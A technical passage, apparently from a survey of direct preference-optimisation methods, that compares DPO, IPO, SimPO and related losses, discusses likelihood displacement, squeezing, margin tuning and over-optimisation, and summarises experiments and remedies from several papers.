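To compare the losses on equal terms, return to DPO's gap h and to a single pair that judges have labelled many times, with a share p preferring the first answer. With β = 1 and a target margin, the average loss is

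$$-p \log \sigma(h - \gamma) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-h - \gamma)$$

γ appears with the same sign in both terms because each label requires its own winner to lead by γ. The loss is lowest where pσ(γ − h) = (1 − p)σ(γ + h). Writing z for $e^h$ and clearing the fractions gives

$$(1-p)\,e^{-\gamma} z^2 - (2p-1)\,z - p\,e^{-\gamma} = 0$$

The best gap is the logarithm of the positive root. At γ = 0 the root is p/(1 − p), which is DPO's answer.

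| Loss | p = 60% | p = 80% | p = 99% | p = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 1 | 0.41 | 1.39 | 4.60 | ∞ |
| DPO, β = 0.5 (scaled) | 0.81 | 2.77 | 9.19 | ∞ |
| DPO, β = 1, γ = 1 (shifted) | 0.73 | 2.15 | 5.59 | ∞ |
| Hinge on h, δ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 or more |
| IPO, τ = 0.1 (limited) | 1 | 3 | 4.9 | 5 |

The first row is the log-odds of the judges' preference, as before. Halving β doubles every finite gap, so the policy moves twice as far on both doubtful and clear pairs.

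Halving β doubles every finite gap, so the policy moves twice as far on doubtful pairs and on clear ones.

Adding γ = 1 widens the best gap by 0.33, 0.77 and 0.99. The increase approaches γ as the judges agree more and is zero when they split evenly. At 60% agreement, the best gap is 0.73, below the supposed minimum of 1. The best gap reaches 1 only if enough of the labels agree. A single label per pair always meets this condition, and the best gap is then infinite with or without γ.

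The hinge loss produces the same gap whether a bare majority or nearly all of the labels favour an answer. While the gap is below 1, each label for the majority's answer pushes it up and each label against pushes it down with equal force, so the gap grows. Above 1, only the labels against the majority's answer have an effect, and they bring the gap back down to 1. If all the labels agree, every gap of 1 or more gives the same loss, so training doesn't push the gap any higher.

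IPO's gap is (p − ½)/τ, which grows linearly with the size of the majority. Going from 60% to 80% adds 2 to the gap, while going from 99% to 100% adds only 0.1. Of the logistic and squared losses in the table, only IPO's has a finite best gap when every label agrees. The sizes in this row depend on the choice of τ, so the rows are best compared by how they grow from left to right.

Subtracting γ also changes the assumed model of how judges choose. If two answers have equal rewards and γ = 1, each has a 27% chance of beating the other, and the remaining 46% can be read as the chance of a tie. Preference datasets of this kind record no ties, so fitting the model moves the rewards further apart to make ties less likely.

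### Raising the target

Meng and colleagues tested the margin γ on Mistral-7B after ordinary fine-tuning on chat data. As γ rose, ranking accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred answer had the higher reward, kept rising. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose, then fell. The two measures can differ because ranking accuracy compares two recorded answers, whereas the win rate depends on new text that the policy writes. A larger γ also spread the reward differences more widely and lowered the average log-probability of the preferred answers. Meng and colleagues suggest a trade-off between fitting the rewards and keeping the probabilities well calibrated, but do not test it.

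Removing the margin lowered SimPO's win rate from 21.5% to 16.8% in this setting, and from 32.1% to 30.9% for a version of Mistral already trained to follow instructions. The second drop is within the benchmark's standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Removing the division by length lowered the win rates much more, to 11.9% and 19.1%. Even without the margin, SimPO scored above DPO and IPO in both settings, so γ explains only part of its advantage.

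Meng and colleagues recommend β between 2.0 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5, but two of the four γ values they chose fall outside that range.

| Starting model | β | γ | Target lead per token, γ/β | Equivalent ratio of token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| Mistral, instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3, base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3, instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
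| Llama 3, instruct, better labels | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 1.3 |

The last two columns put the settings in comparable units. In the first row, the target is for a typical token of the preferred answer to be 2.2 times as probable as a typical token of the other, which for two 300-token answers is a total log-odds of 240. The last row has the largest γ in the table, but its target per token is smaller than in three of the other rows because its β is larger by an even greater factor. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* searched β from 2.5 to 10 and γ from 0.3 to 1.0 for SimPO. This covers targets from 0.03 to 0.4 per token, so it would have missed the settings that Meng and colleagues found best for three of their five models.

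### Tuning β and γ together

Because the target depends on γ/β, changing β changes the effect of a fixed γ. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ξ-DPO* that this coupling makes SimPO hard to tune, and that β also filters the data. When the preferred response leads by 0.5 per token, the gradient is nearly zero at β = 10 but not at β = 5. A developer who raises β to strengthen the gradient on badly misordered pairs therefore also removes well-ordered pairs from training.

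They also argue that the right γ depends on the data. On "low-gap" data the two answers are close in quality, so they share many tokens and a wide separation makes little sense. To test this, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with three values of γ on each kind of data.

| Data | β | γ | γ/β | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-gap | 2 | 6 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Low-gap | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 46.9 |
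| Low-gap | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| High-gap | 10 | 6 | 0.6 | 31.5 |
| High-gap | 10 | 3 | 0.3 | 30.7 |
| High-gap | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 30.2 |

The collapse at γ = 6 suggests that low-gap data need a small margin, but β also differs between the two halves of the table. On low-gap data, γ = 6 sets a target of 3 per token, which would make a typical preferred token 20 times as probable as a dispreferred one. No high-gap run had a target above 0.6. The results fit the coupling argument well, but they can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of γ/β.

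Fan and colleagues' remedy is to measure the lead as a ratio. Writing a for an answer's average log-probability per token, they define

$$m = \frac{a_w - a_l}{|a_w + a_l|}$$

β multiplies both rewards, so it cancels out of m. Since log-probabilities are never positive, m lies between −1 and 1. If the preferred answer has an average log-probability of −0.5 and the other −1.0, m is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. Training treats the denominator as a constant, so the gradient still comes only from the difference between the two answers.

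The loss is the square of ξ − m while m is below the target ξ. Above ξ, a leaky rectifier, which shrinks negative inputs almost to zero, removes nearly all of the gradient. The loss is similar to SLiC-HF's hinge but smoother, because its gradient shrinks as m approaches ξ from below. Changing SimPO's logistic loss to a squared one is not an equivalent transformation, although Fan and colleagues present it as one, because a logistic loss has no finite best gap when every label agrees.

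A developer can compute ξ before training. Fan and colleagues measure m for every pair under the starting model and set ξ to the 95th percentile for low-gap data, or the 99.9th for high-gap data. The resulting values were 0.35 and 0.28 on two low-gap datasets, and 0.45 and 0.9 on two high-gap ones. The scale is uneven. A ratio of 0.35 means that the dispreferred answer's average log-probability is about twice as far below zero as the preferred answer's, while 0.9 means it is 19 times as far, which few pairs are likely to reach.

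Across four starting models, the ratio loss achieved a length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 that was 1.9 to 3.3 points higher than SimPO's. Moving the percentile between 90 and 95 on low-gap data changed the result by only 1.1 points, and moving it between 97 and 99.9 on high-gap data changed it by 0.8. The developer still has to decide whether their data is low-gap or high-gap. Fan and colleagues infer this from the strength of the reward model that labelled the pairs, reasoning that a stronger one can tell closer answers apart.

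Their ablation is relevant to the choice between a minimum gap and a limit. When they removed the rectifier, so that the squared loss pulled wider gaps back to ξ, the win rate on Llama 3 fell from 57.5% to 21.7%, slightly below the untrained starting model's 24.0%. Replacing the rectifier with one that removes the gradient completely gave 57.2%. In this loss, at least, pulling back pairs that have passed the target greatly lowers the win rate. The result is weaker evidence against IPO, which also pulls gaps back but scored 40.6% on the same model. IPO measures the gap relative to a reference model, so a pair that the starting model already ranks correctly is not over its target when training begins.

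### A margin or a stand-in for the reference model

Meng and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adding the minimum gap γ to DPO, where it should help if it helps in its own right. The win rate rose from 15.1% to 15.2% on the base version of Mistral and fell from 26.8% to 23.0% on the instruction-following version. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) ran the same test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *RainbowPO* and found that performance declined steadily as γ rose.

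The DPO loss applies a log-sigmoid to β times the policy's log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one, minus β times the reference model's log-odds. The reference term is fixed during training, so it already acts as a target margin that differs for each pair. SimPO has no reference term and uses a constant, γ, instead. Zhao, Winata and colleagues conclude that γ is better understood as a reference model than as a margin. Such a model would favour every preferred answer by the same amount per token.

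They then mixed the two, weighting the real reference model by α and the constant by 1 − α. Setting α to 0 gives SimPO, and setting it to 1 gives length-normalised DPO. Values in between gave the best results. On Llama 3, mixing raised the length-adjusted win rate of length-normalised DPO from 44.3% to 47.5%, while adding γ and keeping the reference model at full weight lowered it to 42.8%. The standard errors are about 0.8 points, but they don't cover variation between training runs. The two versions give the real reference model different weights, so some of the gain may come from reducing that weight rather than from the margin.

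### Drift without a reference model

SimPO's critics object that without a reference model, little besides a small learning rate keeps the policy near its starting point. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, make the objection precise. They start from an objective that rewards entropy and omits the reference model:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \alpha H(\pi), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) \propto e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}$$

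Solving for the reward and substituting it into the Bradley–Terry model gives SimPO's loss without the length division or γ. Çağatan and Akgün regard both as practical additions. Setting the reference model's weight to zero in the two-weight loss discussed earlier gives the same result.

The optimal policy no longer depends on the reference probabilities. In the three-answer example with α = 1, it gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, whatever probabilities the starting model gave them. A fluent answer and a nonsensical one with the same reward would be equally likely. A real SimPO run avoids this because it starts from a fluent model and stops long before the optimum.

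Çağatan and Akgün tested the entropy objective in online RLHF, where the policy generates new answers during training and a reward model scores them. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. With a KL penalty, training was stable at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. With an entropy bonus instead, the models over-optimised at that rate whatever the size of the bonus. At 10⁻⁷ the smallest and largest models trained stably, but the smallest did about as well with no bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed even at 5 × 10⁻⁸, though this may be chance, since each setting had a single run. The entropy bonus generally failed because it grows when the policy makes its own answers less likely, so it doesn't pull the policy back as it drifts, as a growing KL penalty does.

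SimPO trains on recorded answers, so that evidence applies to it only indirectly. Çağatan and Akgün also ran SimPO itself on the 1-billion-parameter model. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which works for DPO, it over-optimised at every γ from 0 to 2. The answers' log-probabilities fell extremely far, and a larger γ made the problem worse. At 2 × 10⁻⁷ it performed well. Elsewhere they suggest that a fixed margin helps stabilise SimPO by standing in for the reference model. Their sweep gives this little support, since the runs with no margin failed less badly than those with a large one.

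Meng and colleagues accept that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the model's text degenerates. They say that a small learning rate, varied training data and the robustness of large models keep drift low in practice. They measured a reasonably small KL divergence on held-out preferred answers, and raising β reduced it further, though the effect was smaller than in DPO. But after users reported that the released Llama 3 model had lost other abilities, they retrained it at lower learning rates.

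| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted (%) | GSM8K (%) | MMLU, general knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| Learning rate 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| Learning rate 10⁻⁶ (released) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

Doubling the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ raised chat performance by 9 points but lowered the mathematics score by nearly 20. The objection is correct for this model, because a low learning rate was preventing the damage that a reference model is supposed to prevent. The mathematics score of Google's Gemma-2-9B, however, stayed between 87.4% and 88.3% at learning rates from 6 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, against 87.4% before training. How much protection SimPO needs therefore depends on the model, and a developer can't determine it from β or γ.

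## The case that the gap alone cannot protect good answers

Temperature, an upper limit and a minimum gap all act on the difference between two answers' log-probabilities. Critics of all three argue that controlling this difference cannot keep a good answer likely, because the difference can widen while both answers become less likely.

Suppose that, for some prompt, the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.30 and the dispreferred one 0.20. The table compares two policies that training might produce.

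| | Preferred | Dispreferred | All other answers | Gap h | DPO loss, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Preferred answer rises | 0.40 | 0.0013 | 0.60 | 5.3 | 0.463 |
| Preferred answer falls | 0.03 | 0.0001 | 0.97 | 5.3 | 0.463 |

Both policies make the preferred answer 300 times as probable as the rejected one, so they have the same gap and the same loss. Yet one gives the preferred answer 40% of the time and the other only 3%. Changing β or subtracting γ changes the loss by the same amount for both policies. IPO with a target gap of 5.3 has a loss of zero for both, and would also have a loss of zero for a policy that gave the two answers probabilities of 0.003 and 0.00001.

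Training can lower the loss while the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

### Why the preferred answer falls

DPO pushes the preferred answer's log-probability up exactly as hard as it pushes the other one down, so a fall needs explaining. The cause is that both pushes act on the same parameters. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small training step changes the preferred answer's log-probability in proportion to

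$$\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l$$

The first term is the direct effect of raising the preferred answer's probability. The second is the side effect of lowering the rejected answer's probability, which is large when the model represents the two answers similarly. If the side effect is larger than the direct effect, the preferred answer's probability falls. β multiplies both terms by the same factor, so it cannot change whether that probability rises or falls in that step.

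Earlier explanations attributed displacement to limited model capacity, long answers, large datasets or the fine-tuning that precedes DPO. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found that several of these factors affect how the probabilities change. Razin and colleagues showed that displacement also occurs in a much simpler setting. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, with single-token answers. After a short round of ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they trained each model with DPO on one prompt at a time and averaged the results over ten prompts.

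| Model | Preferred | Dispreferred | Largest fall in preferred answer | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Variants of "no" and "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Variants of "no" and "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
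| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Variants of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The largest fall in the preferred answer's probability was harmless, because the probability moved to versions of "yes" with different capitalisation or a leading space. When the two answers had similar meanings, some of the probability moved to words with the opposite meaning. Razin and colleagues report similar findings for IPO and for models that skipped the first round of fine-tuning.

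Their explanation starts from how a model scores tokens. The model turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary also has a vector, the unembedding, and the token's logit is the inner product of the two. To raise "No" above "Never", training moves the hidden embedding in the direction of "No" minus "Never". This changes the logit of every token whose unembedding has a component along that direction.

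An invented example with two coordinates, negativity and emphasis, shows how this can favour "Yes". Let "No" be (1, 0), "Never" (1.5, 1) and "Yes" (−1, 0). The direction of movement is then (−0.5, −1). Moving away from "Never" also means moving away from negation, because "Never" is more negative than "No". Each unit of movement lowers the logit of "No" by 0.5 and that of "Never" by 1.75, but raises that of "Yes" by 0.5. If "No", "Never" and "Yes" start at probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, three units of movement take them to 0.30, 0.0004 and 0.70.

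### From similar pairs to lost refusals

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden embeddings at every token position, giving one vector for each answer, $S_w$ and $S_l$. Their centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = S_w \cdot S_l - \|S_w\|^2$$

The score is the gradient expression with its sign reversed and embeddings in place of gradients, so a high score predicts a fall in the good answer's probability. Computing it takes one pass over the dataset. The derivation treats hidden embeddings as freely adjustable and sets some coefficients to 1, so the score needed an empirical test.

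They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The preferred answers' log-probability fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the falls, although earlier work had suggested it as a warning sign. The similarity of the two answers' final embeddings did not predict them either.

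Razin and colleagues showed the practical risk when they tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests, though both already refused most of them. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. A judge model marked refusals as preferred, and a reward model broke ties. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so most pairs compared similar answers, like "No" and "Never".

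| Refusal rate on training prompts (%) | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5 | 54.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4 | 33.4 |

Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Training for helpfulness can't explain the drop, because the training was meant only to increase refusals. Pairs of refusals aren't the only cause either, since training on pairs in which neither answer was a refusal also lowered refusal rates.

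Razin and colleagues solved the problem by keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, and refusals rose. For this filter, they divided the embedding sums by answer length, because the plain score tends to be high when the dispreferred answer is longer. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but when they kept more, refusals fell again. The remedy therefore discards at least 85% of the data, and they did not test whether it improves general instruction following.

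### Squeezing probability towards the likeliest answer

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, identify another way for good answers to lose probability. Because of the softmax function, a gradient step that lowers one token's probability also raises the logit of every other token in proportion to that other token's current probability, so the most likely of the other tokens gains the most.

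The table shows the effect of one such step, of size 1, on four tokens. In both cases the step pushes down D.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D unlikely, before | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| D unlikely, after | 0.89 | 0.087 | 0.021 | 0.002 |
| D likely, before | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| D likely, after | 0.59 | 0.075 | 0.031 | 0.30 |

When D is likely, the probability it loses is shared among the other tokens, but when D is unlikely, it has almost none to lose, and A's probability rises while B's and C's fall. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It matters for DPO because people or other models often wrote the answers in preference datasets, so the policy may assign low probability even to the preferred ones.

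Ren and Sutherland tested this on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 preference pairs. During DPO, every type of answer they tracked became less likely, including rephrasings of the preferred answer. To find where the probability went, they tracked the model's most likely next token at each point in the preferred answer, given the words before it. Over eight epochs, the total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63. The most likely tokens don't necessarily form a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability explains why some trained models repeat phrases.

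Squeezing cannot explain why the preferred answer's probability falls in the one-token experiments. When two one-token answers follow the same prompt, the softmax terms in the upward and downward pushes cancel, so the preferred token would always gain probability if each logit could move independently. The falls must therefore come from shared embeddings. In longer answers, the terms stop cancelling once the two texts diverge, because the words preceding each push are then different.

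The two causes also need different precautions. Ren and Sutherland expect less squeezing when the policy generates the training answers itself, since it already assigns them high probability. But the models in the refusal experiment generated their own answers and still refused less often after training, so this precaution doesn't protect against pairs that are too similar.

### When the fall is harmless

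A lower probability for the recorded answer is a problem only if worse answers replace it. Most prompts have many good answers, and the dataset records one of them. If the policy shifts probability from "Paris." to "The capital is Paris.", the first answer becomes less likely but the user loses nothing. Razin and colleagues call such displacement benign. They note that DPO has improved many models' instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often benign in that setting.

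There is also a mathematical reason to expect some decline. *MaPPO* (2025), which proposes a way to soften the push on dispreferred answers, recounts an argument that Rafailov and a later group of co-authors based on the KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) \le 0$$

Any change away from the reference model lowers the average log-probability that the policy assigns to the reference model's own answers. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers first, which makes those answers resemble its typical output. A fall in their log-probability is then partly a sign that the policy has changed.

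The argument does not make a fall in the preferred answer's probability inevitable, as *MaPPO*'s summary suggests. In the opening example, that probability rises under one policy, yet the average is still −0.83 because the dispreferred answer's fall outweighs the rise. Developers also can't tell a move to better answers from a move to worse ones by using the formula or logging the preferred answer's probability, so they have to look at what the policy now writes. That was easy for refusals, which a judge model could label, but Razin and colleagues consider it hard to describe in general which answers gain probability.

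### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy adds a likelihood term to the loss, as SLiC-HF does with its reference answers:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\beta h) - \lambda \log \pi(y_w \mid x)$$

DPO's gradient shrinks as the gap grows, while the weight λ on the new term stays constant. Late in training, the term therefore dominates on well-separated pairs and raises the preferred answer's probability again. In the refusal experiment, the term prevented the drop, but filtering the data raised refusals more. One possible reason is that the term trains the model to imitate every preferred answer, including bad ones that were preferred only because the alternative was worse. When both answers complied with an unsafe request, the term trained the model to comply.

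DPO-Positive, from the 2024 *Smaug* paper by Pal and colleagues, applies the correction only when the preferred answer has fallen below its probability under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[h - \lambda \max\left(0,\; \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x)}\right)\right]\right)$$

In the opening example with λ = 5, the loss stays at 0.463 if the preferred answer's probability rises but becomes 1.05 if it falls to 0.03, which is higher than before training. The penalty disappears once the preferred answer is back at its starting probability, so this loss pushes the policy to imitate that answer less than a constant likelihood term does. But it adds another setting, and it protects only the recorded answer, so other good answers can still lose probability. The loss also penalises a policy that replaces the recorded answer with an equally good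 one.

Another approach is to weaken the push on the dispreferred answer. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply its log-ratio by a factor f, usually a little below 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - f\,\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

With f = 0.9, the quantity that β multiplies is 4.80 if the preferred answer rises to 0.40 and 4.54 if it falls to 0.03, so the loss is now lower for the rise. The factor also reduces the side effect in the gradient expression to $f\, g_w \cdot g_l$. Yang and colleagues prove that a step with this factor leaves the preferred answer more probable than a DPO step from the same point would, whenever $g_w \cdot g_l$ is positive on average. It was positive for 71% of the UltraFeedback test pairs. However, the step with the factor usually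 widens the gap less than the DPO step does.

The method also departs from DPO's derivation, because β log Z(x) no longer cancels. The loss omits the leftover (1 − f)β log Z(x), so the policy that minimises it is no longer the optimum of the RLHF objective.

The table shows MT-Bench scores for models trained on UltraFeedback.

| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 5.64 | 5.88 |
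| DPO (f = 1) | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| f = 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| f = 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| f = 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| f = 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| f rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.52 | 7.04 |

Weakening the push too much clearly hurts. The gains over DPO are at most about 0.2 points, and they come from the best of 16 variants for each model, so some of the advantage may be luck. The effect on probabilities is much larger. At f = 0.95, perplexity on held-out preferred answers was 4.5, against 19.0 after DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, so the typical token was about four times as probable. For the Llama model, this increase came with no gain on MT-Bench, and raising f to 1.05 made the model produce unreadable text.

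Pushing dispreferred answers down also has benefits that a weaker push may lose. Tajwar and colleagues found that methods with this push performed much better than those without it. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that this push may help DPO generalise better than ordinary fine-tuning.

Ideally, then, the push would weaken only where it does harm. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, attributes squeezing to dispreferred answers that are already easy to reject, rather than to preference training as such. Mouiche and Bahi's *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) applies the same idea to language models by replacing the constant f with a gate that depends on the dispreferred answer's typical probability per token. With their settings, the gate falls from 0.99 at a probability of 0.2 to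 0.5 at 0.1 and 0.08 at 0.05.

The table compares several remedies tested on Pythia-410M, a very small model. Each column gives a change in log-probability during training. "Unrelated answers" are texts that are neither the preferred nor the rejected answer in the pair.

| Method | Preferred minus dispreferred | Preferred answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
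| DPO-Shift | 14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on both answers | 8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| IPO | 8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gated DPO | 8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

IPO and gated DPO widened the gap by the same amount, but unrelated answers lost far more probability under IPO, which supports the critics' main claim. However, IPO avoided most of the fall that DPO caused, because its loss stops widening the gap sooner, leaving less time for side effects to build up. An upper limit on the gap can therefore reduce displacement without ruling it out.

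DPO-Shift barely helped here, unlike in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Yang and colleagues trained much larger models for one epoch, while Mouiche and Bahi trained for five or six, and either difference could matter. The third row shows results for a remedy that Ren and Sutherland proposed. Before DPO, the model is fine-tuned on the dispreferred answers as well as the preferred ones, so that the dispreferred answers are no longer unlikely when DPO starts pushing their probability down. In Ren and Sutherland's experiment, after four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to the standard model's 69% of the time, and Claude 3 preferred them 60% of the time. In Mouiche and Bahi's later comparison, the remedy protected unrelated answers somewhat but not the preferred ones.

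The need for a remedy varies with the model and data. On the same dataset, DPO lowered preferred answers by 6.2 for Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B, and on UltraFeedback it raised them by 1.1 for LLaMA-7B. Evidence that gating improves the text itself is limited. Language models judged the gated versions better in 52% to 69% of comparisons, but on only 30 prompts.

### One setting for good and bad behaviour

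In a related criticism, *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) argues that a loss based on the gap must change the policy even on prompts that the reference model already handles well. The gap is zero whenever the policy matches the reference model, whether or not the reference model is right. If the data contain any preference, moving the policy away from the reference model then lowers the loss.

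Suppose two prompts each have two possible answers, 80% of judges prefer the first answer on each prompt, and the ideal policy gives that answer 80% of the time. The reference model already does so on one prompt, but on the other it gives each answer half the time. DPO multiplies the odds of the first answer by $4^{1/\beta}$ on both prompts.

| Probability of the first answer (%) | Reference model already right | Reference model undecided |
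|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 80 | 50 |
| DPO, β = 1 | 94 | 80 |
| DPO, β = 2 | 89 | 67 |
| IPO, τ = 0.3 | 92 | 73 |
| Loss of Hu and colleagues, λ = 0.5 | 80 | 70 |

At β = 1, DPO corrects the second prompt exactly but overshoots on the first. Raising β reduces the overshoot but weakens the correction. Hu and colleagues prove that this trade-off affects a broad family of losses that includes DPO, IPO and SLiC. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof to any definition of the ideal policy that gives every answer a nonzero probability.

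Their loss compares the policy with the judges and with the reference model separately:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x) + \pi(y_l \mid x)}\right] + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

The first term is lowest when the policy's odds match the judges' preferences, and the second is lowest when the policy matches the reference model. If the reference model already matches those preferences, both terms are lowest at the same point and the policy stays there. Otherwise, the policy settles between the judges' preferences and the reference model. For the undecided prompt in the example, the first answer's probability is (0.8 + 0.5λ)/(1 + λ). The 2025 paper adds a second loss that regresses the policy's implied preference towards a weighted average of the judges' preference and the reference model's.

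The KL term also acts against displacement, because it averages over the reference model's answers and grows without limit as the probability of any of them approaches zero. In the opening example, the term is 0.83 if the preferred answer's probability rises and 1.88 if it falls. In practice, the developer estimates the term from sampled answers, so it does little to protect a good answer that the reference model rarely gives.

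Whether DPO's overshoot counts as damage depends on the goal. A developer who wants the best answer as often as possible may welcome a rise from 80% to 94%. The criticism is stronger where the judges legitimately disagree and the policy should reflect that disagreement. The guarantee also assumes that the labels reflect the judges' true proportions. With a single label in favour of the first answer, the loss at λ = 0.5 would move the prompt that was already right from 80% to 93%, which is still better than DPO's optimum of 100%.

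In tests with three possible answers and known preferences, only the new loss both kept a good reference policy and improved a bad one. On dialogue data, Hu, Kong and colleagues found that Pythia-2.8B models trained with either of their losses won more comparisons, judged by GPT-4, than models trained with DPO or IPO. The 2024 paper also tested the link between DPO and RLHF by adding the same weight penalty to both objectives. The two objectives had the same solution without the penalty, but their solutions diverged as the penalty grew. Real training runs always include some constraint like this, if only early stopping, so the KL penalty in DPO's derivation is an unreliable guide to which answers a trained policy will keep.

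## Do language models overfit as predicted, and does limiting the gap help?

The bandit experiments used to argue for an upper limit on the gap trained small policies for thousands of steps. Language models may not fail in the same way, because they share parameters across prompts and usually see each pair only once or a few times.

A policy overfits when it matches the labels of its training pairs so closely that the reference model no longer restrains it. It over-optimises when its text gets worse while the training objective keeps improving. One can happen without the other. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, describe over-optimisation as a counterfactual problem, in which the policy begins to write answers that nobody compared and whose quality cannot be determined from the dataset.

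If Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues are right about language models, DPO's drift should depend little on β, and IPO should prevent the damage. If tuning β is enough, drift should fall as β rises, and a suitable β should preserve quality to the end of training. If the damage comes from answers outside the pairs, quality should fall under every loss that acts only on the gap, perhaps before the policy has seen any pair twice.

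### One pass over Reddit summaries

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They used DPO, IPO and a version of SLiC that measures the gap from a reference model, each at seven values of β. Every run lasted one epoch at the same learning rate. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the human-written ones.

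Under all three losses, the win rate rose with KL divergence from the reference model and then fell. Most runs with a low β had their highest win rate in the first quarter of the epoch, then declined while the divergence kept growing. A quarter of an epoch is about 23,000 pairs, or 180 updates, so repeated passes over the same labels cannot explain the decline. The timing is approximate because each run had only four intermediate checkpoints and a win rate from 256 posts has a standard error of about 3 points.

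The curves fit a formula from earlier work on RLHF. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for fitted constants, it is

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The formula peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, where its derivative is zero. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well as the formula. The data therefore support a rise and fall but don't single out this formula.

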